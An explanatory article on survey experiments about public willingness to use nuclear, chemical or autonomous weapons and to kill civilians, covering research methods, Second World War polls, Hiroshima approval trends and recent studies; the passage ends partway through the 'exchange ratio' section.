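# Survey experiments on public and elite willingness to abandon weapons restraint in war

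## What is a survey experiment on weapons restraint, and how should its numbers be read?

A survey experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text or question, to see how the wording affects their answers. For more than a decade, political scientists have used the method to study how people judge nuclear strikes, the bombing of civilians and, more recently, weapons that pick their own targets. Respondents typically read about an imagined war and say what they would want their government to do.

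Researchers use survey experiments because answers to ordinary polls can mislead. In *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026), more than two-thirds of the American adults surveyed strongly supported a general ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Yet *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) found that Americans became far more willing to use nuclear weapons once those weapons had an advantage over conventional ones. People can support a ban in a poll without giving anything up, so researchers present scenarios in which restraint would mean losing soldiers or leaving a target standing, and count how many people still object to using the weapon.

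### Restraint, taboo and immunity

Weapons restraint means holding back from a weapon or a way of fighting that is available and might be militarily useful, for moral, legal or prudential reasons. In 1139, for example, the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians as hateful to God. Hitler avoided large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared that the Allies would gas Germany in return, according to an account that Allison and colleagues cite. An outside observer would have trouble telling these motives apart, since the weapon goes unused in either case.

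Nuclear weapons pose the same difficulty. No state has used one in war since 1945, and scholars disagree about why. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), argues that a nuclear taboo has developed, which she described to SGI Quarterly as "a normative prohibition" on use. In her view, the revulsion extends to all nuclear weapons, including small battlefield ones, and uses that some American officials once found plausible have become "practically unthinkable". Sceptics answer that fear of retaliation, or of setting a precedent, would produce the same decades of non-use. The historical record fits both accounts, which is a large part of why researchers turned to experiments.

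Noncombatant immunity is an older and broader rule that forbids deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. Under the laws of war, civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend fall under a separate principle, proportionality, which weighs them against the military gain. A scenario about bombing a city to break the enemy's will therefore tests support for immunity itself. A scenario about bombing a munitions factory with people living nearby, which is close to the one Allison and colleagues chose, mostly tests how much unintended harm respondents will tolerate.

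### Autonomous weapons, human control and decision support

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Governments have argued over the exact wording for years in a United Nations forum, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Other definitions that Sari sets out in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) are also based on selecting and engaging targets. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, which respondents could easily get wrong. For example, a drone that selects and attacks tanks on its own is autonomous even if an officer chose the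 tank model and the valley to search.

In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The depth of that agreement is open to doubt, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". By November, governments had still not decided whether any future rules would bind them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the draft definition workable but complained that the text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Whether a weapon targets people also matters when reading a survey, because the definition covers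 both a system that shoots at incoming missiles and one that attacks infantry, and a respondent who hears only "autonomous weapon" may picture either.

Human control is the means by which people direct, limit and stop a weapon, and remain answerable for it. The phrase in the GGE on LAWS draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The measures listed there include limits on the types of target, on the duration and area of an operation, and on the number of attacks the system may make by itself, as well as a way to deactivate it in time. An autonomous weapon can be subject to all of these. A survey question that asks respondents to choose between "autonomous" and "under human control" therefore treats the two as opposites, although the diplomats expect the same weapon to be both.

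Decision support is military AI that analyses data or proposes targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. It does not count as an autonomous weapon as long as a person really does decide on each attack. It is already in use, and ThePrint describes mounting concern over AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. An officer may study a proposed target for an hour or approve it in seconds, and a survey question that includes only the phrase "a human who makes the final decision" covers both cases.

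### How researchers build a vignette experiment

In the most common design, respondents answer questions after reading a vignette, a short invented scenario often written like a news story. Most teams now recruit respondents online from panels of people who have volunteered to take surveys. Allison and colleagues, for instance, used the platform Prolific and filled quotas so that their sample matched the American population on age, sex and ethnicity. They say the sample is still not fully representative, because people who join survey panels may differ from other people in ways the quotas do not capture.

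Software then randomly assigns each respondent to one version of the vignette. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in age, politics and even traits that nobody thought to measure, such as having a brother in the army. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they read. Readers often confuse random assignment with random sampling, which would make the respondents as a whole resemble the country's population.

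Ideally, the groups read texts that differ in only one respect. The control group reads a basic story, and the treatment group reads the same story with the feature under study added or altered. In experiments in the United States and India that he describes in Lawfare, political scientist Joshua Schwartz varied only which country was using nuclear weapons. Many teams reuse each other's scenarios so that results can be compared across studies. The experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) all use versions of a story about a war with Iran that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino wrote to resemble President Truman's dilemma in 1945.

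The outcome question comes last and must be identical for everyone. A researcher might ask respondents to rate the strike on a scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, then compare the groups' average ratings or the percentage of each group that approves.

### Reading the difference

Suppose a team wants to know whether danger to soldiers makes people more willing to use autonomous weapons. All the figures here are invented. The team recruits 400 people. Half of them, the control group, read that the army could send autonomous drones to clear enemy fighters from a town. The other half, the treatment group, read the same story plus a sentence saying that about 500 soldiers would die if the army sent infantry instead. In the control group, 60 of 200 people, or 30%, support using the drones. In the treatment group, 90 of 200 do, or 45%. The estimated effect of the extra sentence is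 the difference, 15 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be due to chance in who was assigned to each group. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 / 200) + (0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 0.048. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 9 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 6 to about 24 points. If the team repeated the whole study many times, roughly 95 in 100 of its intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the effect could still be slight or very large, and halving the uncertainty would require four times as many people.

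A journalist could accurately report this result as "support jumps by half when soldiers are at risk", which describes the difference between the groups, or as "most people reject killer drones even to save soldiers", which describes the level of support. The level is less reliable because it depends heavily on who is in the panel and how the story is phrased, whereas random assignment makes the difference less vulnerable to these influences. The 15-point difference is a net figure. The extra sentence may have put some respondents off while winning over a larger number, so the share of people who would change their minds may be higher than 15%.

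Comparisons between subgroups are even less reliable. If half of each group are women, and the effect is 20 points among men and 10 among women, each estimate rests on only 100 people per version and has an interval of about plus or minus 13 points. The 10-point gap has an interval of about plus or minus 19 points, so the team has no good evidence that the effect differs between men and women.

### Conjoint experiments

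A vignette experiment of this kind isolates one feature, or a few. A conjoint experiment varies several features of each option at once, to estimate how much each one counts. The study by Allison and colleagues shows how it works. Their 1,046 respondents read about a conflict in which Japan faced both China and Russia, and then about possible American strikes on a weapons factory. The computer drew four features of every strike at random:

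- the country that owned the factory, China or Russia
- the weapon, which could be nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber
- the chance of success, 95% or 65%
- the deaths, given as "some", "many" or "a massive amount"

The researchers were deliberately vague about deaths because exact counts are seldom known before an attack and because they worried that precise figures would numb people. Respondents saw the strikes in pairs, rated each one on a five-point scale and then picked the one they would prefer if they had to choose. Each person did this ten times.

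Those features combine into 72 different strikes. Testing each as a separate vignette with 200 people would take 14,400 respondents. A conjoint needs far fewer because each rating helps estimate the effects of several features at once. To estimate the effect of the chance of success, the researchers compare ratings of all the strikes with a 95% chance, about half of some 20,000 ratings, with ratings of all the strikes with a 65% chance. Since the computer drew the other features at random, they balance out between the two groups. The difference in average ratings is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the answer when one feature changes and the rest vary as they did in the study. Here the better odds raised approval by about 0.18 of a point on the five-point scale.

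One person's answers resemble each other, so 20,000 ratings from 1,046 people contain less information than 20,000 ratings from 20,000 different people. The statistical analysis has to account for this, and the study's analysis does. An average effect also depends on the options offered. Respondents who can choose among six weapons may treat the nuclear option differently from respondents who have only one alternative.

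### Preferring, approving and wanting the weapon built

Survey results sometimes seem to contradict each other only because the questions differed. A preference question makes respondents choose between options, such as a nuclear strike and a conventional one, and a person may pick the less bad of two strikes while detesting both. In the conjoint just described, respondents had to choose one strike from every pair, so strikes were chosen exactly half the time overall. Yet only 26.5% of respondents approved even of the strikes with the better odds. Treating the share of times a strike was chosen as the share of the public in favour would greatly overstate support.

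Approval is a judgement of one option on its own. Researchers often tell respondents that the president has already ordered a strike, then ask whether they approve. Support measured this way can be higher than preference, because people who would have chosen otherwise may still support a decision once their government has made it. Some teams, including Allison's, instead ask whether respondents would approve of a strike that the military is only considering. The two kinds of approval figure are hard to compare because only the first can be raised by support for a decision already made.

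Support for developing a weapon is also different from support for using it. Someone may want the country to build autonomous weapons to deter an enemy that has them, and still oppose using them in battle. Someone else may oppose spending money on them in peacetime but want them used once a war has started and they exist. A poll in which 60% favour development is therefore weak evidence of how many people would accept a particular attack, and opposition to development is equally weak evidence that the public would object in war.

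### How a taboo would look in the data

People who hold a taboo against a weapon object to it on principle, whatever its results, while people who weigh costs and benefits object conditionally. When researchers raise the stakes so that using the weapon brings greater benefits, only the conditional opposition should weaken. The table gives invented levels of support for a conventional strike and a nuclear strike with the same death toll and chance of success.

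| Soldiers' lives the strike would save | Conventional strike | Nuclear strike, if a taboo holds | Nuclear strike, if people weigh only its immediate results | Nuclear strike, if they also fear the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 10% | 55% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 70% | 10% | 70% | 55% |

Under a taboo, support for nuclear use stays low and flat. Where people weigh only the immediate results, it matches support for conventional use at every step. Respondents in the last column also dislike nuclear weapons more than conventional ones, but because they worry that other states will follow the example, which was the main reason Press and colleagues found for opposition to nuclear use. A gap in support between the two weapons therefore doesn't prove a taboo. Researchers have to look at whether support rises with the stakes and ask respondents what else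 they expect to follow from the strike. Allison and colleagues, for example, asked how likely a counterattack would be after each type of weapon.

Averages also hide differences between groups. If half the public held the taboo and half weighed only the immediate results, overall support for the nuclear strike would rise from 25% through about 33% to 40% as the stakes rose, even though half the public never changed its view. At the lowest stakes, the result would be indistinguishable from the one in the fear-of-precedent column. Real data can show a similar pattern. In the American conjoint, better odds of success raised approval of nuclear strikes by only about half as much as approval of conventional ones. That might reflect a minority, or a majority, whom no odds would sway. It might also come from the scale, since a person who already gives a strike the lowest possible rating can come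 to dislike it somewhat less without changing the answer.

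## What did the public say about bombing cities and the atomic bomb during and after the Second World War?

Pollsters asked the public about weapons restraint during the Second World War, while governments were abandoning it and decades before the first survey experiments on the subject. It was the first major war in which they could do so, because national polls began only in the 1930s. Respondents had relatives at the front and, in Britain, lived under German bombing, conditions that no hypothetical scenario can reproduce.

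### Reprisals against German cities

In October 1940, about a month into the Blitz, the British Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's British affiliate, polled people on reprisals. After mentioning the "indiscriminate German bombing of this country", it asked whether they would approve if the Royal Air Force (RAF) did the same to German civilians. Opinion was evenly split, with 46% on each side, according to Airminded's *Vox pops — I* (2011), a post on a historian's blog about air warfare. Time's *In the Air* noted soon afterwards that the interviews took place before the great raid on Coventry, which had "probably changed the score".

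In April 1941 the institute asked again, and 54% approved while 37% disapproved. (A press report of the time, preserved in Papers Past's *Reprisals*, gives 53% and 38%.) The April question left out the earlier reminder of German bombing, and that omission should, if anything, have lowered approval. The April sample also had more women, 55% against 46%, and women may have been a little less keen on bombing. In an August 1943 institute poll on the bombing of Rome, 88% of men and 81% of women approved, according to Home Intelligence (1943), the government unit that monitored civilian morale. The true rise in approval over the winter of 1940–41 may therefore have been larger than eight points.

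In April, interviewers also recorded people's reasons. About 37% of respondents wanted revenge or thought the Germans deserved it, while only 10% said that bombing civilians would shorten the war, stop the raids or break German morale. Opponents who gave moral reasons, such as not sinking to Hitler's level, made up 15% of respondents. Another 18% called the idea futile, unwise or a waste of bombs, so by this count fewer than half of the opponents objected on principle.

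The News Chronicle published a regional breakdown in May 1941, probably from the same poll:

| Region | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner London | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Midlands | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Outer London and South-East | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Glasgow and Clydeside | 54% | 43% | 4% |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| North Riding, Cumberland and Westmorland | 76% | 15% | 9% |

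The newspaper concluded that support ran "almost in inverse ratio to the amount of bombing experienced". The psychologist P. E. Vernon went further that October, writing that heavily bombed people were "not generally in favor of reprisals". Airminded's *The other vector* traces this claim into later scholarship. The poll figures don't support Vernon's claim. Opponents led only in inner London, and their two-point lead was well within the margin of error for a poll of about 2,200 people nationwide. Supporters led by around ten points on Clydeside and in the Midlands, which include Coventry and Birmingham.

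The newspaper's weaker claim, that bombed areas were less keen than safe ones, fits the table. But the poll can't show that being bombed made people more merciful, because inner London also differed from rural Cumberland in class, politics and much else. Home Intelligence's *Points from Regions* (1940), a morale report from that August, is some evidence against that effect. It described growing feeling in favour of reprisals, and resentment in raided towns that British bombers were bringing their bombs home when they couldn't find their targets.

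In July 1943, when the RAF was burning whole German cities, interviewers asked Britons how they felt when they heard of a heavy raid on one. According to figures reprinted in Bunk's *Defeating Death Only with Death*, an excerpt from a book on civilians in war, 35% were very pleased and wanted more, and 24% were satisfied or thought it just. 11% felt pity but considered the raids necessary, and 12% felt sorry for the Germans.

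### American opinion on bombing and on gas

In 1938, 90% of Americans thought all nations should agree not to bomb women and children in cities, according to YouGov (2022). After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, two-thirds favoured the indiscriminate bombing of Japanese cities, as Bunk reports. The two answers can be consistent, because the 1938 question was about a mutual agreement, and a person can want such an agreement and still want to hit back at an enemy who attacks first. Even so, near-unanimous support for the rule in peacetime was a poor guide to what people would accept once at war.

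Hatred of Japan also played a part. Valentino (2016), in *Moral Character or Character of War?*, cites a 1944 poll that asked Americans what to do with Japan after the war, and 13% chose to "kill all Japanese". But he also notes that there was virtually no public opposition to bombing German civilians.

Americans objected far more to poison gas. Gallup asked whether they would approve of using it against the Japanese if it would shorten the war in the Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum, 75% disapproved in September 1944, 65% in March 1945, after the battle for Iwo Jima had begun, and 54% in June, as the fighting on Okinawa was ending. These polls are about as close as history comes to the experiments that raise the stakes step by step. Opposition fell by 21 points in nine months as American losses mounted, so many people's opposition must have been conditional.

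Even so, in the August 1945 poll that found overwhelming approval of the atomic bomb, 50% opposed using gas even if it would reduce American casualties, according to an American Heritage article on the decision to drop the bomb. They evidently objected to gas in particular, since many of them approved of a weapon that had just killed far more civilians than a gas attack on dug-in troops would have. Memories of the First World War and fear of retaliation probably both contributed. American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) recounts that Army planners believed they could overcome what they called a prejudice with "a program of education" comparing gas to flamethrowers and napalm. They never tried this, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

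The comparison may understate opposition to the atomic bomb. Using gas was only a proposal, whereas the bomb had already been dropped and the war was ending, so some respondents may have been endorsing their government or the victory rather than the bombing itself.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

The most quoted figure in this literature comes from an August 1945 Gallup poll that asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Gallup's (2005) trend table shows that 85% approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. The table dates the interviews to 10–15 August, when Japan was negotiating its surrender, but a later Gallup article places them about two weeks after the bombings, when Americans already knew they had won. The difference matters because, if the later date is right, respondents were judging the bombings after they had succeeded.

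Fortune magazine's poll, which Elmo Roper's firm carried out that September, offered graded options. Jackson (1945), in *The Quarter's Polls*, printed the results:

| "How you feel about our use of the atomic bomb" | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States should not have used any | 4.5% |
| It should have dropped one on an unpopulated region first, and one on a city only if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% |
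| It should have used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| It should have rushed to drop many more bombs before Japan could surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

A yes-or-no question would not have revealed the 14% who wanted a warning shot or the 23% who wished more Japanese cities had burned. The second, third and fourth options add up to 90% who accepted an atomic attack on a city at least as a last resort.

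Some months later the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans what they would have done "if you had been the one to decide". According to Bunk, 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities, and 26% would have bombed a place without people. Only 4% would have refused to use the bomb, about the same share as in the Fortune poll. Support for a demonstration on an unpopulated place was nearly twice as high as in that poll, perhaps because the option did not commit people to bombing a city next, or because imagining that they were making the decision made them more cautious.

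What people believed the bomb had achieved helps to explain these numbers. In the same Fortune survey, more than half of respondents thought Japan would have held out for at least another six months without it. People could approve of using the bomb and still be uneasy about it. In a Gallup poll published that December, 34% wished that nobody had ever discovered it.

### What polls in the 1940s could not measure

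American pollsters of the time gave interviewers quotas to fill instead of sampling at random. Gallup, who mainly wanted to predict elections, set his quotas to match voters rather than the population. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, found that one of his polls from December 1940 had 33% women, 3% African Americans and 12% Southerners, when their shares of the population were 50%, 9% and 25%. Within the quotas, interviewers could pick whom they liked, and they preferred safe districts and approachable people. Almost 30% of a typical sample had been to college, compared with 11% of adults. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes random sampling, so it makes these polls look more reliable than they were.

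On questions about military force, the polls' sampling biases often cancelled out, because the polls underrepresented both women, who were more dovish, and Southerners, who were more hawkish. When Berinsky and colleagues reweighted answers about compulsory military service to match the census, support never shifted by more than half a point. The same may not hold for every question about gas or bombing. In the August 1945 poll, though, men and women, and the middle and working classes, approved at the same rate, according to American Heritage, so correcting the balance between those groups would barely change the 85%.

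Public ignorance is a more serious problem. British ministers told the public that the RAF was attacking military and industrial targets, even after it began aiming at city centres, and censors on both sides of the Atlantic controlled what newspapers could print. The April 1941 question asked whether the RAF should adopt a policy of bombing civilians, at a time when its crews often missed whole towns. Sherry (1987), in *The Rise of American Air Power*, stresses that people struggled to comprehend the air war even as it unfolded. Eberhart (2020), in an account of an early postwar survey, reports that 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. But American occupation authorities censored reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a respondent in 1945 could approve of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities" with only a vague idea of the burns and radiation sickness it caused.

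### Approval of Hiroshima since 1945

The best-known trend combines Gallup's polls with two by the Pew Research Center. The last column leaves out people without an opinion.

| Year | Question | For | Against | Unsure | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gallup: approve? | 85% | 10% | 5% | 89% |
| 1990 | Gallup: looking back, approve? | 53% | 41% | 6% | 56% |
| 1995 | Same | 59% | 35% | 6% | 63% |
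| 2005 | Same | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| 2015 | Pew: justified? | 56% | 34% | 10% | 62% |
| 2025 | Pew: justified? ("Not sure" offered) | 35% | 31% | 33% | 53% |

Approval of the atomic bombings fell by about 30 points between 1945 and 1990, then stayed level for 25 years. Gallup's series has no readings between those two dates, so it doesn't show when the fall happened. Approval then dropped from 56% in 2015 to 35% in June 2025, but the two surveys were conducted differently. As Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) explains, the 2015 survey was by telephone and did not offer "Not sure" as an answer, whereas most people in 2025 could select it. The share calling the bombings unjustified also fell. Among people who took a side, support fell by about 9 points instead of 21, and even that comparison is uncertain because the "Not sure" option may have drawn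 more people from one side than from the other.

When Valentino repeated the graded Fortune question in the early 2010s, about 20% of Americans said the United States should have dropped no bombs, 30% wanted a demonstration first, 30% endorsed what happened, and under 3% wanted more bombs. In a 2015 repeat, 14% said it should have dropped none, although 34% told Pew in the same year that the bombings were unjustified. Many people who called the bombings unjustified would seem to have accepted a demonstration if given that choice.

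In *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Sagan and Sinclair (2024) report a June 2024 survey of 2,000 people in which 37% rejected any use of the atomic bomb and only 19% endorsed the two bombings. They then told those who had rejected the bomb that Japan was refusing to surrender and asked them to choose again, and 46% opted to end the war and let Japan keep its government. They told those who had wanted a demonstration that it had failed, and 82% of this group then accepted nuclear or conventional attacks on cities. After all the follow-ups, 41% of the whole sample were willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, and 51% would attack cities with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Within about a year, measured American support for the atomic bombings was therefore 19%, 35% or 41%, depending on the question.

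### A growing norm or a distant war

One explanation for the long decline is that Americans have come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, as Tannenwald's account of the taboo would suggest. Other attitudes moved in the same direction. Gallup found that 69% called the development of the bomb a good thing in 1945, but by 1998, 61% called it a bad thing. *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kafura 2020) reports that 66% said in 2020 that no country should be allowed nuclear weapons.

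The rival explanation, which Sagan and Sinclair favor, is that Americans have forgotten what was at stake. They argue that the public still wants whatever wins the war and saves American lives, and they found that some opponents of the bombing were isolationists who thought the country should stay out of foreign quarrels. Valentino accepts that moral views have shifted somewhat, but also points to the low American death tolls of recent wars and to growing doubt that killing civilians works. If support for noncombatant immunity had grown, one would expect more people to favor an agreement not to bomb women and children than in 1938. Support had fallen to 71% when YouGov repeated the question in 2022, though more people said they had no opinion.

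Sagan and Sinclair's follow-up questions are weaker evidence than they look, because they report asking them only of people who had chosen no bombs or a demonstration. People who endorsed the bombings were not told, for example, that Japan might surrender if it could keep its emperor. The questions could therefore only move people towards force. Even after this pressure, 41% were willing to use an atomic bomb on a city, less than half of the 90% who accepted it in 1945. About 17% of the sample still chose to end the war without a surrender, whereas under 5% rejected the bomb in 1945, when respondents faced no such pressure.

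Forgetfulness also fails to explain some of the disapproval. In 2005, 80% of Americans believed that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, yet only 57% approved of using them. At least 18% of the public must therefore have disapproved despite believing that the bombs saved American lives. The gap between men and women, which was absent in 1945 but had reached 31 points by 2005, is also hard to explain by distance, because the war is equally remote for both. The age gap is less informative. In 2025, 48% of people over 65 called the bombings justified, compared with 27% of those under 30. Either distance or a norm against the weapon could explain this difference, because young adults are both further from the war and more likely to have grown up with any such norm.

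A poll from the Korean War complicates both explanations. In August 1950, with American-led forces facing possible defeat, the public opposed using the atom bomb there by 60% to 28%, according to Gallup. American soldiers were dying in that war, so distance can't explain the opposition. But only five years had passed since Hiroshima, which is not long for a moral norm to take hold, and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb the year before. Many Americans may have feared a wider war. The retrospective polls can't settle the matter because none of them made respondents choose between enemy civilians and their own soldiers. Sagan and Valentino noted this gap and wrote their scenario about Iran to address it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

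## Would people accept nuclear strikes and mass civilian deaths to save their own soldiers?

Before Sagan and Valentino wrote about Iran, they and Daryl Press tested a case in which no American soldiers were in danger. Respondents in *Atomic Aversion* read that Al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with either a conventional or a nuclear strike. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success in every version of the story, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version.

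When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70%, and to about half when it fell to 45%. Press and colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and care mainly about how well a weapon does its job.

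Effectiveness clearly mattered, since support for the nuclear strike more than doubled when its odds were better. But the aversion looks stronger than that conclusion suggests. If people had cared only about immediate results, about half would have picked the nuclear strike when the odds were equal, yet about four-fifths avoided it. Even when the conventional strike was more likely to fail than to succeed, about half of respondents still chose it, at the risk of leaving terrorists with a bomb. Many people dropped their objection when the nuclear strike was more likely to work, so it wasn't a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, but they wanted a large advantage before doing so.

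### Twenty thousand soldiers or an Iranian city

The Al Qaeda scenario did not test noncombatant immunity, because the same number of civilians died whichever weapon was used. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested it with a scenario in which saving American soldiers meant killing Iranian civilians. In 2015, they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could continue a ground invasion, in which another 20,000 Americans would die, or try to end the war by attacking a major Iranian city from the air.

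One group read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, another about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and a third about conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. The researchers asked people which course they preferred and whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike. The table combines figures from the two researchers' later summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, with figures from Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017).

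| Strike on the city | Preferred it to the invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | at least 59% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | about 59% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | less than half | about 59% |

The top two rows differ only in the weapon, and switching from conventional to nuclear bombing lowered preference for the strike by 11 points. This aversion to nuclear weapons explains only part of the opposition. Since 33% rejected even the conventional bombing, roughly three-quarters of the 44% who rejected the smaller nuclear strike would probably have refused to kill that many civilians with any weapon.

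Approval barely changed when the death toll rose from 100,000 to 2 million. Sagan called the difference "statistically insignificant, but politically, I think, very significant", according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). The preference figures are less bleak, because fewer than half of people preferred the larger strike to the invasion, while most preferred each of the other strikes. About 59% approved of the larger strike, so at least 9% of the group must have approved of an attack they would not have chosen, which means some of the approval was deference to a decision already made.

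Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had internalized neither a nuclear taboo nor a strong norm of noncombatant immunity (quoted in The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). This is true of the majority, but a large minority may firmly hold the norm of noncombatant immunity, since a third of respondents would have let 20,000 of their own soldiers die rather than bomb a city with conventional weapons.

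### What happened when peace was an option

In another version of the survey, Sagan and Valentino offered a deal with Iran as an alternative to the invasion and the smaller nuclear strike. They modeled it on the United States' decision to let Japan keep its emperor in 1945. Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, would lose his political power but stay on as a spiritual leader, and would be immune from prosecution for war crimes. Preble reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred the strike, which leaves about 19% for the invasion.

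Adding the peaceful deal as an option cut support for the nuclear strike by about 16 points, more than the 11-point difference in support between nuclear and conventional bombing. More than a quarter of the strike's supporters apparently wanted to avoid an invasion and would do so peacefully if they could. If a survey offers only an invasion or the mass killing of civilians, researchers can't distinguish these people from those who want the killing.

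But 40% of respondents still chose to kill 100,000 civilians when neither an invasion nor a nuclear strike was necessary to end the war. Sagan and Valentino inferred that something other than weighing American lives against Iranian ones motivated this choice, and Preble called it a hunger for vengeance. Some respondents did write about Iranians in vengeful terms. Others may have doubted that Khamenei would keep his side of the deal, or thought that leniency would encourage another attack. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on the share who wanted revenge for its own sake.

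### Are Americans unusual?

Some scholars suspected that Americans were more hawkish than people in other Western democracies. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested this with a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They compared nuclear strikes with conventional ones, varying how effective the strikes would be and how many civilians they would kill.

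Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, followed by Americans and the French, who were about equally willing. The British were consistently the least willing. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* points out that the Israeli sample included Arab citizens, who tend to oppose the use of force more than Jewish Israelis do. A sample of only Jewish Israelis would probably have been even more willing.

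In all four countries, a majority or near-majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than the conventional alternative, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. Within each country, people were more willing to use force if they valued their compatriots' lives above those of foreign civilians or had a stronger desire for retribution.

Support fell as more civilians died, which seems to conflict with the Iran survey, where approval stayed flat. One possible reason is that Dill and colleagues described the civilian deaths as collateral, whereas the strike in the Iran scenario was meant to work by killing civilians. People who have already accepted the deliberate destruction of a city may no longer be influenced by how many people die. All four countries also have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it, so these results may not apply to democracies without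 them. Sukin and others have run related experiments in other countries, and the results from Russia and China belong with the discussion of non-democracies.

### From 100 soldiers to 40,000

Sagan and Valentino fixed the number of soldiers at 20,000, so they could not tell whether people would support a nuclear strike to save fewer. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues varied that number. They recruited 2,957 American adults through Prolific in autumn 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans.

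Respondents read a mock news report about a war that began when Iran sank an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors. The United States would eventually win the ground war, but a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, would end it sooner and prevent any further American deaths. Different groups read that continuing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. Half of each group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half read that it would kill 2 million. Everyone then said which option they would prefer if they had to choose.

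The table shows the share who preferred the strike and the number of civilians who would die for each soldier saved. The shares are calculated from the counts in the study's supplement.

| American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred strike killing 100,000 | Civilians per soldier | Preferred strike killing 2 million | Civilians per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | – | 14.8% | – |
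| 100 | 20.8% | 1,000 | 22.7% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 100 | 24.7% | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 12.5 | 31.9% | 250 |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 5 | 35.9% | 100 |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 2.5 | 35.9% | 50 |

Support for the smaller strike rose with each increase in the number of soldiers at stake. Support for the larger strike also rose, but stopped rising at 20,000 soldiers. Under a taboo, support would have stayed flat as the number grew. About half of the rise in support for the smaller strike between 100 and 40,000 soldiers came from people who said they preferred it only slightly, a group that grew from 6% to 21%. The group who strongly preferred it grew from 8% to 15%.

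The top row is less reliable than the others. Slovic and colleagues surveyed the groups who saw no number on 30 October 2024, about a month after the rest, because they had been surprised by how many people would use a nuclear weapon to save only 100 soldiers. Random assignment therefore does not guarantee that these groups resemble the others. In between, Iran fired missiles at Israel and Israel bombed Iran, though that would probably have raised hostility to Iran. These respondents also read about political tension and public opposition to the war instead of the number of deaths. The jump of seven or eight points from the top row to the next is probably real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning 100 deaths.

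### A thousand civilians for each soldier

The row for 100 soldiers contains the study's most disturbing result. Dividing the civilian deaths by the soldiers saved gives an exchange ratio:

- 100,000 civilians ÷ 100 soldiers = 1,000 civilians for each soldier
- 2,000,000 civilians ÷ 100 soldiers = 20,000 civilians for each soldier

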